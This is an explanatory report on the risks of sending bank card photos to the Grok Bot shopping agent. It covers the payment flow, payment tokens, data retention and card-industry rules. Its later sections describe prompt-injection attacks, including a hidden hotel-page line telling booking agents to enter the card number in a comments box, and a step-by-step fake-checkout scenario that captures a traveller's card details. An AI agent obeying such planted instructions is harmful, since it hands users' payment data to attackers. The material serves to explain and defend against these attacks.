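# Risks of sending credit card photos to Grok Bot for agent bookings, October 2026

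## How Grok Bot makes purchases and what a card photo reveals

In mid-October 2026, an X user reported that Grok Bot, an AI agent from Elon Musk's SpaceX group, had booked him a flight after he sent it a photo of his bank card. Musk endorsed the practice and promised that SpaceX would cover losses. *Elon Musk Gives Financial Advice* (IBTimes UK, 2026) covers his advice to photograph one's card.

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening a web page or filling in a form. A plain chatbot could tell the user which flight is cheapest, but an agent can buy the ticket on the airline's site, so it needs some way to pay.

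### The agent and the company behind it

The company that runs Grok Bot was called xAI until SpaceX acquired it on 2 February 2026. It launched Grok Bot as SpaceXAI, and its website now uses the name SpaceXSI.

SpaceXAI launched Grok Bot on 11 August 2026. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), the agent has its own computer, signs in to the tools its user already has, and comes back to the user only when something needs approval. The computer is in a data centre and has a browser, a command line and file storage. It keeps running when the user closes their laptop, and it keeps files and signed-in sessions between tasks. A user can set up several Bots for different jobs, but they all share one computer and can see the files on it. SpaceXAI separates different users' computers at the hardware level.

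Grok Bot shops through a browser, using the same pages as a human customer, so it can buy from shops that have no arrangement with SpaceXAI. The company's overview, *Grok Bot*, includes a dinner reservation among its suggested everyday jobs. Some sites block automated visitors or traffic from data centres, and the agent should then hand the step to its user, according to the company's *Frequently asked questions*. Grok Bot is a separate product from the older Grok chat app. It picks a model for each task, sometimes one of SpaceXAI's own and sometimes one from an outside provider.

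At first, only subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium could use Grok Bot. (Cursor is a coding tool, and Grok Bot runs on Cursor accounts.) SpaceXAI opened it to cheaper plans on 26 August. On 12 October, *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) announced a single plan combining the company's products, with a Plus tier at $8 a month and a Premium tier at $30. The top tier, Ultra, costs $200, according to GadgetBond's *The X Subscription bundles Grok, Cursor, and X Premium into one plan* (2026). Grok Bot comes with Premium and the tiers above it, so new customers pay at least $30 a month to use it, except for some accounts that can get a trial.

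SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told analysts on 20 October that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier that month, double the September number. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a Fortune article of 3 November, reported both this growth and Musk's admission that the cost of serving those users was "unsustainably high relative to revenue". The 800,000 figure covers all uses, including work for businesses, which Shotwell called the fastest-growing category. It does not show how many people shop with the agent or how many have sent it a card photo.

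### How the agent pays

To buy something, the agent opens the shop's site, chooses the item, fills in the buyer's details and goes to the checkout. SpaceXAI's guide *Use the computer and apps*, updated on 12 November, a month after the flight booking, lists three ways to pay. The agent can use a card the user has saved in Vault, the product's store for logins and cards. It can ask the user to enter a card in a Secure Form, which passes the values to the web page without showing them to the model. Or it can use a connected wallet such as Link, from the payments company Stripe.

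The list does not include a photo in the chat. If the October booking went as the user described, the photo worked anyway, presumably because the models behind Grok Bot can read text in images. A model that can do this can read the sixteen digits on a card, and the agent can then type them into the checkout form like any other text.

Unlike a Secure Form, a photo exposes the card number to the model. In chats in the Grok Bot app, the agent can also see the number and security code of a card saved in Vault so that it can type them at checkout, according to SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, which the company updated on 23 November. Sending a photo, however, also puts an image of the number in the conversation.

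### What a card shows and what it hides

The front of a typical card shows the card number, the expiry date and the holder's name. The first digits of the number identify the bank that issued the card, the next ones identify the account, and the last is a check digit calculated from all the others. If a model misreads one digit in a blurry photo, the check digit no longer matches, and the checkout page can reject the number immediately. The expiry date and the security code have no check digit, so a mistake in either usually goes unnoticed until the bank declines the payment.

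Online shops ask for a card's security code as a sign that the buyer holds the card. Most cards, including ordinary Visa cards, have a three-digit code on the back, so a photo of the front doesn't show it. American Express prints a four-digit code on the front, so a photo of that side shows the full set of card details. Some banks have moved all the details to the back and left the front nearly bare.

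A photo of either side of the card doesn't show the PIN, and it shows only the chip's metal contacts, not the secret key inside. When someone pays at a till, the chip uses that key to compute a new code for that payment, which the bank checks. The key never leaves the chip, so someone who has only the photo can't build a working copy of it. They also can't withdraw cash from a machine.

The photo also lacks the billing address, which some shops ask for. This hinders an agent less than a stranger who finds the picture, because an agent with access to its user's email will often already have the address.

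### From the checkout form to the bank's decision

An online card payment takes a few seconds and passes through several companies:

1. The buyer, or an agent acting for the buyer, fills in the form. The card form in *Vaulted cards at checkout*, a guide for developers of online shops, has fields for the card number, the expiry date and the CVV, which is the trade's name for the security code.
2. The details go to a payment processor, a company that handles card payments for shops. Often the processor itself supplies the form fields, and then the number never touches the shop's own computers.
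3. The shop or the bank may call for an extra check through 3D Secure, a system that lets the issuing bank confirm who is paying. The bank either waves the buyer through on the information it has, or asks the cardholder to approve the payment in a banking app or type in a code from a text message.
4. The processor sends the request through the shop's bank and the card network (Visa or Mastercard, for instance) to the bank that issued the card.
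5. The issuing bank decides. It looks at whether the account is open, whether the expiry date and any security code match its records, whether there is enough money or credit, and whether the purchase looks like fraud. An approval sets the money aside, and the shop collects it later.

European Union and British rules require the extra check for many online purchases, with exceptions, while the United States has no general equivalent. Shops also have some choice. When a customer saves a card while paying, PayPal lets developers trigger 3D Secure every time or only when required. It also lets shops skip verification if the customer saves a card without buying anything.

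If bank card verification comes up, the agent is supposed to stop, because SpaceXAI lists it among the steps that Grok Bot hands over to the user. The user takes control of the cloud computer, completes the check and tells the agent to continue. The company also warns users never to paste one-time codes into ordinary chat, which would give the agent the one thing missing from the card photo.

### Why the printed details can be enough

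At a till, the chip is evidence that the card is present, and the PIN is evidence that the right person is holding it. An online shop gets neither. It receives a set of numbers and cannot tell from them whether the person typing has the card, a photo of it, or details copied from a stolen list.

Sometimes even the security code is unnecessary. *Card Vaulting*, a developer guide from the payment processor Priority Commerce, includes a sample $25 sale. The request contains a card number, expiry date and customer name but no security code, and the sample response is marked "Approved". The example shows that a shop can put through a sale using only details printed on the front of many cards, though it doesn't establish that a given bank would approve the charge.

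The same sample request also includes an instruction for the processor to store the card so that the shop can charge it again later. This is routine and lets returning customers pay with one click. It also means that once the details have been entered successfully, further charges can be made without anyone typing the number again.

A card photo still doesn't guarantee that a payment will go through. Banks decline purchases that don't fit the cardholder's habits, and processors ask for information beyond the card itself. For payments with saved PayPal and Venmo accounts, PayPal requires shops to collect data for judging fraud risk and warns that payments without it are likely to fail. Controls meant to stop thieves may also block a legitimate purchase by Grok Bot because it comes from a computer in a distant data centre.

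### Substitutes for the card number

The payment industry addresses the weakness of printed card details by giving the agent a payment token, a less valuable substitute for the card number that works only under set conditions. In Mastercard's description of the process for AI agents, the user authorises the agent's platform to make purchases, the platform obtains a token from the card network, and the agent types the token into the ordinary card fields at checkout. The token looks like a normal card number and is exchanged for the real account details later, where the agent can't see them. If a traveller's token works only at one airline, a thief can't use it to buy a laptop but might still be able to buy a ticket from that airline.

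A single-use card, which is a virtual card number for one approved purchase, offers more protection. In the version Stripe describes in *Enable agents to spend*, the agent requests a specific amount for a specific seller, the customer approves it, and Link returns a credential that works once. If the agent asks for $240 to pay an airline and the customer agrees, a thief who copies the number after the ticket purchase can't use it. The agent never receives the customer's real card details, as Stripe also stresses in *Giving agents the ability to pay*. The service is open only to customers in the United States and Canada, though they can buy from sellers elsewhere.

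A card photo has none of these limits built in. The number on it works at any shop that takes the card, for any amount the bank will allow, until the card expires or the bank cancels it.

### Three different harms

The simplest risk is that the agent buys the wrong thing. A user might ask for a flight on Friday the 13th and get one on the 14th, or get a nonrefundable fare because it was the cheapest. The user then loses the price of the ticket or the fee to change it, even though the card details went only where the user intended. Safer payment methods do little to prevent this. A single-use card can still be charged for the wrong flight, and a user who hasn't noticed the wrong date will also approve the bank's extra check. Checking the booking before payment does help.

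A leak of the card details is a separate risk that doesn't depend on a purchase. The photo might stay in a chat history that somebody else gets into, in a file on the shared cloud computer, or in records at a company that handles the conversation. It can leak months after the agent has booked the right flight at the right price. Whoever finds it can try the card number anywhere, and the holder may learn of it only from a bank statement. A leaked token or single-use card would be of little use to that person.

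An attacker can also cause a purchase or a disclosure by deceiving the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a page, message or file and an AI agent wrongly follows it as an instruction. For example, a hotel site could contain a line in white letters on a white background, invisible to human visitors, telling booking assistants to confirm the guest's identity by entering the full card number in the comments box. The agent reads this line along with the room prices, and if it obeys, whoever reads the comments gets the card number. Another planted line might tell the agent to add a gift card to the order.

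The trick can work because a language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and has to judge which to obey. To guard against this, Grok Bot's automatic review of actions takes account of the user's request and does not treat text from an email or a web page as part of it. But a model also performs that review, and SpaceXAI advises users to keep explicit approvals as well.

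A bank may find it hard to tell an attack of this kind from an honest mistake or an ordinary theft, since all three can produce the same line on a statement. The card photo matters most when the attack aims to make the agent disclose information, because an agent that has read the photo can leak card details that work for more than the one purchase a single-use card allows.

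## What the public posts of October 2026 show

By the time the user wrote about his flight, Musk had been promoting card photos for several days. He recommended them on 10 October and then showed off a purchase of his own, which caused him some trouble. News reports written in different time zones don't all give the same dates, but the order is clear from the posts' ID numbers, which encode the time of posting. Removing the last 22 binary digits of an ID leaves the number of milliseconds since 4 November 2010.

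| UTC | Texas time | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October, 21:04 | 10 October, 16:04 | Musk tells users they can photograph a card and drop it in the chat |
| 11 October, 05:35 | 11 October, 00:35 | Musk shows a LEGO order placed by Grok Bot |
| 11 October, 08:59 | 11 October, 03:59 | The user Enderman announces that he has cancelled the order |
| 11 October, 12:07 | 11 October, 07:07 | Musk denies it |
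| 15 October, 05:57 | 15 October, 00:57 | Musk answers the post about the flight |

### Musk's advice and the LEGO order

Musk told his followers that they could shop by photographing a credit card and putting the picture in the chat, and that Grok Bot would then look for the best price and place the order. *Elon Musk Tries to Convince Followers* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the whole post, which is one sentence long. Musk attached no conditions to the advice, didn't mention Vault, the Secure Form or Link, and didn't suggest deleting the picture afterwards. A Chinese technology report, *马斯克称给信用卡拍照就能用Grok购物* (快科技, 2026), dates the post to 11 October rather than 10 October because it was already 05:04 in Beijing.

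Eight and a half hours later, Musk posted an example. He had asked the agent to research the most enjoyable LEGO Star Wars kits for young children and order them. Raw Story's *'Just canceled your order'* (2026) quotes him as adding, "As easy as that." His screenshots showed LEGO's confirmation page for five sets, totaling $241.34 on an American Express card. When another user told him that Amazon was blocking the agent, Musk replied that it would find another way and pointed out that it had just bought the LEGO from LEGO's own site.

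Musk, who has more than 240 million followers on X, hadn't blacked anything out in the image. *מאסק ביקש מגרוק להזמין לו לגו, וחשף את פרטיו האישיים* (גינזבורג, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, lists the details it revealed: a delivery address in Austin, a separate billing address, an email address, the order number and the last four digits of the card.

The leak came from Musk's own post. The Yeshiva World's *AI DEMO BACKFIRES*, an English account that tracks the ynet article almost point by point, notes that nobody had reported a breach of Grok. The four card digits were also among the less dangerous items in the picture. An American Express number has fifteen digits, so eleven stayed hidden, and nobody can pay an online shop with the other four. (Some companies' help desks do ask callers for them as proof of identity.)

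The confirmation page for Musk's LEGO order doesn't show how the agent got the card. Landymore treats the order as a demonstration of the card-photo method, and Musk may have meant it as one. He could have sent a photo, but he could also have saved the card in Vault weeks earlier, which would make the order an ordinary use of a documented feature. The image also doesn't show whether he approved the payment, as both ynet and The Yeshiva World point out. It is decent evidence that Grok Bot can complete LEGO's checkout, though it adds very little about the use of card photos.

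### Did anyone cancel the order?

Enderman, a YouTuber with about 154,000 followers on X, took the order number from the screenshot to LEGO's customer service. *马斯克公开购物截图泄露地址和邮箱，遭零零后公开嘲讽* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), on the Chinese site ifeng, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Enderman asked LEGO's AI support assistant to cancel an order, and it greeted him as Elon. After he supplied the order number, the assistant replied that it had sent the cancellation request to a dedicated team and that the result would follow by email.

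Enderman posted two screenshots of this chat under the words "Just canceled your order". On his own evidence, he had only made a request.

Musk replied about three hours later that the address wasn't his home and that the order still stood. He also said that other people had already published the address several times and that his security team receives mail there. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Trolled and Mocked Online After He 'Doxxes Himself'* (2026) repeats this explanation. He then posted another chat in which he had asked Grok Bot to check the order. The agent reported that all five sets were still on LEGO's order page at the original price, with the status "In Warehouse", and that LEGO doesn't let anyone change or cancel an order at that stage.

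Musk probably has the stronger case, because a status page is better evidence than an unanswered request. But an AI agent reported the status, Musk, who sells the agent, relayed it, and none of these accounts quotes LEGO. Landymore, writing two days later, left the question open. By then another joker had posted a chat in which he supposedly got LEGO's assistant to restore the order, add 400 more and change the delivery address. He gave no evidence that LEGO had done any of this.

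Whatever happened to the order, the assistant accepted a stranger as Musk based on a name and a number that millions of people could read. The team behind the assistant may well have asked for more before acting. A buyer who shops through an agent leaves similar records, such as order numbers and confirmation emails, which a criminal can use even without the card number.

The email address in the screenshot was on Grok Bot's mail domain, so messages sent to it reached the agent and not Musk's personal inbox. The agent told Musk that pranksters were flooding its inbox and that somebody had used the address to register a LEGO account. It said it was ignoring all of them and would not reply to anyone. That was the right response, but an agent has to read a message before it can decide to ignore it, so anyone who knows its address can try prompt injection by email. None of the coverage describes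 an attempt that worked. Most users won't publish their agent's address to millions of people, but every shop the agent buys from will have it.

### The flight booking

The post that prompted Musk's promise appeared four days after the LEGO affair. RedUSERS's *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026), from an Argentine technology magazine, describes it most fully. The user wanted to book a flight but found the airline's website confusing, so he gave the job to Grok Bot. He only had to supply a photo of his card. He reported that the agent made the booking quickly and saved him a lot of time.

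Jornal 24 Horas' *Empresa de Musk promete reembolsar quem tiver compras erradas feitas pelo Grok* (2026), a Brazilian report that credits Business Insider, quotes a few of his words in Portuguese translation. He called the process really easy and said he had sent a photo of his credit card and the agent had done everything.

Musk shared the post and commented, "This works well." He added that SpaceX would fully compensate the user if the agent mishandled a purchase or leaked a card, with "never happened yet" in brackets.

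RedUSERS dates the user's post to Thursday, 15 October. Musk replied just before 06:00 UTC that day, when it was still Wednesday evening in California, so the user must have posted either earlier that morning UTC or on Wednesday. Neither report names the user, which makes it hard to judge how independent he is. He may be an ordinary customer who was fed up with a bad website, or he may run one of the many X accounts that exist largely to praise Musk's companies.

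### What the user and Musk left out

Both men had something to gain from a good story, Musk more obviously. That doesn't make the story false. An agent that can buy LEGO can plausibly buy a plane ticket, and nothing in the account goes beyond what the product is built to do. The trouble is how little of it anyone could check. The two reports leave out nearly every detail that matters for the risk:

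- They don't name the airline, the route or the fare. Without these nobody can say whether the agent found a good price, or whether the ticket was refundable if it had picked the wrong date.
- They don't settle whether the card was credit or debit. Both call it a credit card, but Jornal 24 Horas also translates Musk's plain "your card" as "seu cartão de crédito", so a translator may have added the word in the user's case too. A thief with a debit card's details takes money straight out of the holder's bank account, while a fraudulent credit card charge first appears as a debt on a bill.
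- They don't mention an approval step. The user said that the agent did everything, and he might have said the same after tapping "allow" on his phone.
- They don't mention Link. If he had connected it, the airline could have received a single-use card, and the number in the photo might never have reached the checkout.
- They don't say what became of the image, for instance whether he deleted it from the chat afterwards.

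The user mentioned one photo, but many cards don't show the number and security code on the same side. His card may have shown both, the airline may not have asked for the code, or he may have typed it into the chat and not thought it worth mentioning. In most of these cases, the agent had all the card details an online thief would want.

His claim about saving time is just as vague. He didn't say how many minutes he saved or what he was comparing the agent with. Saving the card in Vault or typing it into a Secure Form would have taken perhaps a minute and also spared him the airline's confusing pages. So most of the benefit he described came from using an agent rather than from sending a photo.

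### Why one success says little about how often things go wrong

If Grok Bot botched one flight booking in five, a user who tried it once would still have an 80% chance of a good result. If it botched one in a hundred, the chance would be 99%. A single success is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with the reliable agent as with the unreliable one. A reader who was unsure which of the two Grok Bot is should be almost as unsure after reading a post about one successful booking.

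At 95% confidence, one successful booking rules out only failure rates above 95%. If we generously count Musk's LEGO order as a second test of the same kind, the limit falls to about 78%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take about 300 bookings in a row without a mistake.

Even these figures overstate the post's value as evidence, because they are based on the assumption that the booking was picked at random. The user chose to write about it and Musk chose to share the post. If 1,000 people sent card photos in a week and 200 of the bookings went wrong, Musk would still have 800 satisfied customers to choose from. A post like this one would appear whether the agent was good or mediocre, so it is almost no help in judging the agent's quality.

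The absence of reported booking failures is weak evidence that the agent is reliable, because only five days passed between Musk's advice and his comment on the flight. Travellers often discover a wrong date or a misspelt name much later than that, sometimes at the airport. I think a long silence would count for a little in the agent's favour, since failures attract attention too. News of the LEGO affair spread worldwide in a day, and many journalists would have listened to a user with a ticket to the wrong city.

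A leak takes longer to show up than a booking, and a satisfied user can't tell whether one has happened. He knows the ticket arrived, but not how many copies of the photo exist or who can open them. If a strange charge appears on his statement in March, he will have trouble tracing it to one chat in October, because by then he will have given the same card number to a dozen shops.

This also weakens Musk's "never happened yet" claim. He is better placed than anyone to ask for the complaint figures, but he didn't publish any. It is unclear whether he meant both botched purchases and leaked cards, or only the leaks. The most natural reading is that he knew of no leaked cards, but cards could have leaked without anyone tracing the leaks to Grok Bot.

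The booking didn't test whether the agent can resist prompt injection. That attack requires a page or message containing malicious instructions, and an airline's own website is among the less likely places to find one. An agent could book many flights on such sites and still give away the card number the first time it read a well-written malicious instruction.

A successful booking with one airline does not show that another will allow it. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that by 18 November United had banned AI agents from booking flights for customers. A traveller who read the October post and tried the same thing with United after the ban would have broken the airline's rules, and would have sent the card photo before the agent detected the ban.

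## What company documents and card rules say about storing the photo

The traveller who sent Grok Bot his card photo may well have had a safer way to pay. SpaceXAI had started building one into the product within 18 days of launch. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Bot Desktop Stable* (2026), an outside log of the app's releases, lists "virtual cards" among the new features of version 0.30.0, dated 29 August, with outcomes such as approved, denied and needs authentication. It also lists "Stripe link", which could mean Stripe's Link wallet or an ordinary billing connection. Either way, Link now lists Grok Bot among the agents that can pay with its wallet.

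### Paying through Link

The user connects the wallet once. They sign in to Link from the agent's app, enter their identity and payment details, and set up a passkey, which is a login that a phone or computer unlocks with a fingerprint or a face scan. After that, Link describes a purchase as follows:

1. The user tells the agent what to buy.
2. The agent finds the item, goes to the checkout and sends Link a spend request with a maximum amount.
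3. The user approves or denies the request with a passkey, fingerprint or face scan. Link doesn't accept a password here, because it wants to be sure that a human is approving.
4. Link places a hold for that amount on the user's real card and gives the agent a one-time card.
5. The agent pays the shop with the one-time card, and the final price goes to the user's real card.
6. The purchase appears in the user's Link history.

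If the user ignores the request, it expires and no one is charged. Link's help page gives the time limit as 30 minutes in one answer and 10 minutes in another, so it is safer to assume 10.

The agent doesn't always get a card number. In Stripe's developer guide, the agent first works out how the seller takes payment, which determines the kind of credential it needs. Stripe offers both cards and its own payment tokens. For Muse, Meta's personal agent, Stripe says Link pays directly at more than a million businesses that accept it and issues a single-use card everywhere else. Grok Bot probably works the same way, but Stripe's announcement covers only Muse.

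Grok Bot also has its own approval feature, Auto Review, which checks each action before the agent takes it. If Auto Review finds a reason to stop, the chat shows the proposed action and waits for an answer. SpaceXSI says most actions run without this pause. Users can add an "Ask first" rule for purchases. They can also press "Always allow", which lets similar actions go ahead without asking, or turn Auto Review off, so that nothing checks the agent's actions beforehand.

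An agent that has read a card photo already has the number, so Auto Review and the user's own rules are the only checks on SpaceXAI's side before the agent types it into a shop's form. A mistake by Auto Review matters less with Link, which won't issue a card until a person has approved the amount.

Link's protection has gaps too. The user approves an amount rather than a particular item, so the agent can still spend it on the wrong ticket. Users can also approve a budget and let the agent choose the purchases, which is convenient but means they no longer check each one. Stripe also still has to store the real card details.

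Link's agent wallet is available only to accounts created in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan and Singapore, though Stripe's developer guide lists only two countries. Link also sets a daily spending limit that varies by user, won't raise it on request, and rejects some cards that work in an ordinary Link checkout. A traveller in Britain, or one whose fare is over the limit, would need another way to pay, and sending a photo of the card is the easiest one to think of.

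### What SpaceXAI told users about card photos

An October news report found no public description of the card-photo method in the company materials its author had reviewed. Copies of three documentation pages from later that month don't describe it either, and they assign the payment step to the user. In its privacy page of 23 October, SpaceXSI wrote that the agent should hand over control of the cloud computer for payment confirmations. SpaceXSI gave the same instruction for "a payment or identity check" in its guide to the computer. The 25 October copy of xAI's *Grok Bot security* is the most explicit: at payment steps the agent hands the computer to the user "rather than typing credentials". (The documentation site still has the company's old name in its address.)

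If the flight booking went as the user described, the agent did something that the company's documentation left to the user. The copies of the documentation date from eight to ten days after his post, so the wording may have been different at the time, but SpaceXAI had no obvious reason to remove a description of card photos just after Musk had advertised them.

None of the three pages mentions Vault. That makes it less likely that Musk's LEGO order used a card saved there, though the head of a company can presumably get features early. It also means the flight user may not have had access to Vault. He could have taken over the cloud computer and typed the card details into the airline's page himself, but he was trying to avoid using that website.

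By 23 November, SpaceXSI had changed its documentation, which now has a section headed "Keep passwords and payment details out of the chat". A card photo shows payment details, so the company's written advice now contradicts what Musk recommended in October, although it doesn't mention photos. The text under the heading is less clear. It tells users not to send a password, one-time code or API key (a password for software) in ordinary chat but doesn't list card numbers, so somebody who reads only that sentence could conclude that sending a card is fine.

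The company also contradicts itself about Vault. xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ*, updated on 12 November, says Vault fills in both logins and cards without the model seeing them. The privacy page of 23 November says the agent sees saved cards in the app's chats, and the current version of xAI's *Grok Bot security* agrees. The account on the privacy page is more likely to be right, because it is newer and more specific, and a company has little reason to invent a weakness.

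So Vault is less of an improvement on a photo than the FAQ suggests. It keeps the picture out of the conversation, but a saved card also goes into the checkout form without a separate approval each time. If a user enters the card in a Secure Form instead, the agent will be able to see it later unless the user leaves the box for saving it to Vault unticked.

### Where the photo can leave copies

Nobody has published a record of where a real card photo goes within Grok Bot's systems. The company describes the main places it goes in general terms, and the rest is inference from how such systems usually work.

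The first copy is usually on the phone, because camera apps normally save every picture to the gallery. Many phones also back up the gallery to Apple or Google automatically. SpaceXAI's documents don't cover these copies. A deleted picture often stays in a "recently deleted" folder for about a month.

When the user sends the photo, the app passes the request to Cursor's servers. According to xAI, the work then runs on the user's cloud computer while prompts go to model providers. Conversations sync across all the devices where the user is signed in, so a photo sent from a phone will presumably also appear in the app on an office laptop. Musk told people to drop the picture "in the chat", which could mean more than one chat. SpaceXSI also lets people reach their agent through X Chat or by tagging it in a public post on X, where anyone could see an attached card photo.

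#### The models

Because Grok Bot picks the model, the user can't control which company receives the photo, and the choice can change from one request to the next. SpaceXSI mentions Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as one possibility. In October, xAI still promised usage records showing which model had handled each request. It has since stopped showing this, so users can no longer look up which company received the photo.

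Grok Bot could also send the photo many times during one booking. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so an agent normally resends the conversation, or a shortened version of it, at every step. If Grok Bot includes the photo each time, a 40-step booking could send it to a model 40 times, and to more than one company. This is an inference, and SpaceXAI may well drop old images to save money.

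xAI states that model providers do not keep prompts or outputs, except that they may run classifiers to detect abuse and may store flagged content for an investigation. A photo of a bank card could plausibly trigger a fraud classifier, though no company document covers this. Elsewhere on the same page, xAI says the promise applies "with Privacy Mode on". Privacy Mode is a Cursor setting, so a user who never turned it on can't be sure that the promise covers them.

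With Privacy Mode on, Cursor and its partners also don't train models on the customer's data. SpaceXSI mentions a training opt-out for individual users in the Cursor account settings, which suggests that chats may be used for training if the user hasn't opted out. It doesn't mention an exception for images or card numbers. If a card photo ended up in training data, a model would be unlikely to reproduce a number that appeared there only once. The number would be more likely to leak through the people and systems that prepare the data.

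The privacy page also doesn't specify which employees can open a user's chat. It refers readers to Cursor's privacy policy and security information for the contractual details. The exception for flagged data implies that someone at a model provider may look at some conversations, since investigations usually involve people.

#### Chat history and memory

The copy of the photo in the chat probably lasts the longest. SpaceXSI keeps conversations outside the cloud computer, so they remain when a user wipes the computer's files or resets it. Grok Bot needs stored data to work, so it doesn't support Legacy Privacy Mode, an older Cursor setting.

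An agent also has a memory, where it keeps preferences and summaries of earlier work. It might save "pays with a Visa card", or it might save the card number itself. There is no evidence that Grok Bot saves card numbers this way, but xAI acknowledges that Auto Review doesn't check what an agent writes to its memory, so it wouldn't prevent it. SpaceXSI suggests asking the agent, "What do you remember about me?" This is worth doing after sending a card photo, though the answer doesn't prove what is in the agent's memory.

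#### The cloud computer and its logs

It isn't clear whether Grok Bot saves a picture from the chat on the cloud computer. It could save one to crop or enlarge a blurry number, and the user's other Bots could then open the file too. The computers are all in the United States, and they go to sleep when idle without deleting anything.

The agent may then create a second image of the card number. Programs that operate a browser usually take screenshots and send them to the model to identify what is on the page. If Grok Bot works this way, a screenshot of the completed checkout form would show the number. xAI doesn't say how long it would keep such screenshots.

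Cursor monitors the cloud computers for faults and abuse, and this monitoring excludes customer data. Customers on the Enterprise plan can turn on a record of what their agents do, which Cursor keeps for 90 days after scrubbing the typed commands.

An employee who uses Grok Bot to book a holiday on a work account could send the card photo to the employer's security vendor, because enterprise customers can now route every model request through their own security server or an outside vendor's before the model receives it. In October, xAI also described an optional export of conversation text to the employer's systems. Cursor would redact recognisable credentials first, but the company warned that pattern matching can't catch every secret.

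#### The shop

The shop needs the last copy, and it receives the same card number however the agent got it, so the photo adds no risk here. The shop may also protect the number better than anyone else who handles it. Stripe's *What is a payment vault?* describes a vault that encrypts the card number on arrival, before writing it to disk, and gives the shop a token to use instead. A photo in a chat can't be protected this way because the model has to be able to read it.

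### What deleting the photo removes

A user who regrets sending the photo has several things to delete. The table is based on SpaceXSI's guide to the computer and its FAQ, with inferences in italics.

| Action | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a file on the cloud computer | The file | The chat, and a backup copy from which the file may return |
| Reset the cloud computer | Installed programs, and sometimes very recent changes | Chats, saved files and logins |
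| Delete a Bot | Its profile, conversation and routines | Files and logins on the computer, and whatever Cursor's terms allow the company to retain |
| Delete the Cursor account | All Bots, chats, connected apps and the cloud computer, within 30 days | Files on the user's own devices, *a card saved by the shop, a copy flagged by a model provider* |

The FAQ doesn't explain how to remove a single picture from a chat. The app may offer a way, but it's unclear whether that would also delete the server's copy. The smallest step whose result the company describes is deleting the Bot that received the photo, which also deletes the rest of that Bot's conversation. The only step with a deadline is deleting the whole Cursor account, which a programmer who relies on Cursor for work won't want to do over one photo.

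Under a separate contract for business customers, Cursor deletes or returns data within 30 days of a written request after the service ends. Cursor makes daily encrypted backups of its central systems, but xAI doesn't say whether these contain chats or how long they are kept.

A cardholder who gets a card with a new number from the bank doesn't need to delete every copy of the photo, because the bank will decline charges to the old number. The exception is some subscriptions, which banks move to the new card automatically.

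### The card industry's ban on keeping security codes

Businesses that handle cards work under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, which comes from a council founded by American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa. It is a private standard, not a law. The card networks require banks by contract to follow it, and the banks require the same of the shops and payment companies they serve.

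PCI DSS treats the card number and the security code differently. A shop may keep the number if it has a business need and makes it unreadable in storage, for example by encrypting it. It may use the security code to get a payment authorised, but it must not keep the code afterwards. Encryption doesn't change this, and neither does the customer's permission. (Banks that issue cards have an exception, since they need to check the codes.)

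Once the bank approves a booking, the airline can keep the encrypted card number for the passenger's next trip, but it must delete the security code. Otherwise, a thief who broke into the airline's records could get both.

The ban applies regardless of the record's format. The council applies it to recordings of phone calls in which customers read out their codes, so many call centres pause the recording during payment. There is no obvious reason to treat a photograph more leniently. A business bound by the standard therefore couldn't keep a photo of the front of an American Express card after the payment, because the code is printed there, but it could keep an encrypted photo of the front of most Visa cards.

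#### Does the ban apply to Grok Bot?

PCI DSS covers organisations that store, process or transmit card data, which seems to include SpaceXAI once a user sends it a card photo. Stripe's *Token vault* similarly describes the standard's scope as wherever card data "lives, moves, or is processed". On this reading, the standard covers Grok Bot's chat storage and the model providers that receive the image.

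But the standard was written for the seller's side of a payment. It defines a service provider as a business that handles card data on behalf of another entity, such as a shop or a bank. SpaceXAI handles the data for the cardholder, who is free to photograph the card or write down its security code. Google's Chrome browser saves security codes for users who choose that option, and email companies store many card photos without anyone treating them as payment processors. SpaceXAI could argue that its agent is a similar tool that enters the card number for the cardholder.

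The comparison with email is weak, I'd say, sorry to SpaceXAI's lawyers.

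## Experiments on prompt injection against agents that hold card data

Grok Bot has to read the card number and type it into a form, whereas an email company can store a card photo for years without using it. Before Grok Bot reaches the form, it may read dozens of pages written by strangers. Several teams have tested whether a hostile page can get a shopping agent to hand over card details. In early 2025 this was very easy. The best-defended agents of 2026 are much harder to trick, but the published findings on Grok products are less reassuring.

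### Why a shopping agent is exposed

Prompt injection is most dangerous for an agent that has private data, reads text from untrusted sources, and can send data out. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) also uses the term. Removing any one of the three usually defeats the attack, but comparison shopping needs them all. For example, an agent that has the card number but visits only the airline's own site will rarely encounter a planted instruction, while one that browses the web without the number may obey such an instruction but can't reveal the number.

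An agent that has been sent a card photo holds private data and reads untrusted text as it browses the web. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that any page, advertisement, embedded document or script can carry malicious instructions, and that a browser agent can respond in ways such as opening addresses, clicking buttons and filling in forms. Form filling matters most for card theft, because a checkout form sends the card number to whoever runs the page. An attacker only needs the agent to complete an ordinary checkout on a site the attacker controls.

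### A flight booking on the wrong site

Suppose a traveller in Denver sends Grok Bot a photo of the front of her American Express card, security code included. She asks for the cheapest flight to Boston next Friday. An attack could go like this:

1. The agent searches for fares and opens several results, including a post on a travel forum that the attacker wrote a week earlier.
2. The post advertises a low fare. It also contains text aimed at AI agents, which claims that the airline sells this fare through a partner site and gives the address.
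3. The agent opens the address and finds a copy of the airline's checkout, with the right logo, a flight that really exists and a price of $189.
4. The agent fills in her name, billing address, card number, expiry date and security code.
5. The site saves all of this for the attacker and shows an error message.
6. The agent gives up on the partner site, goes to the airline's real one and buys a ticket for $212.

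The traveller gets a real ticket to Boston, so she has no reason to complain. Meanwhile, the attacker can try the card details at any shop until the bank notices or a shop requires an extra check.

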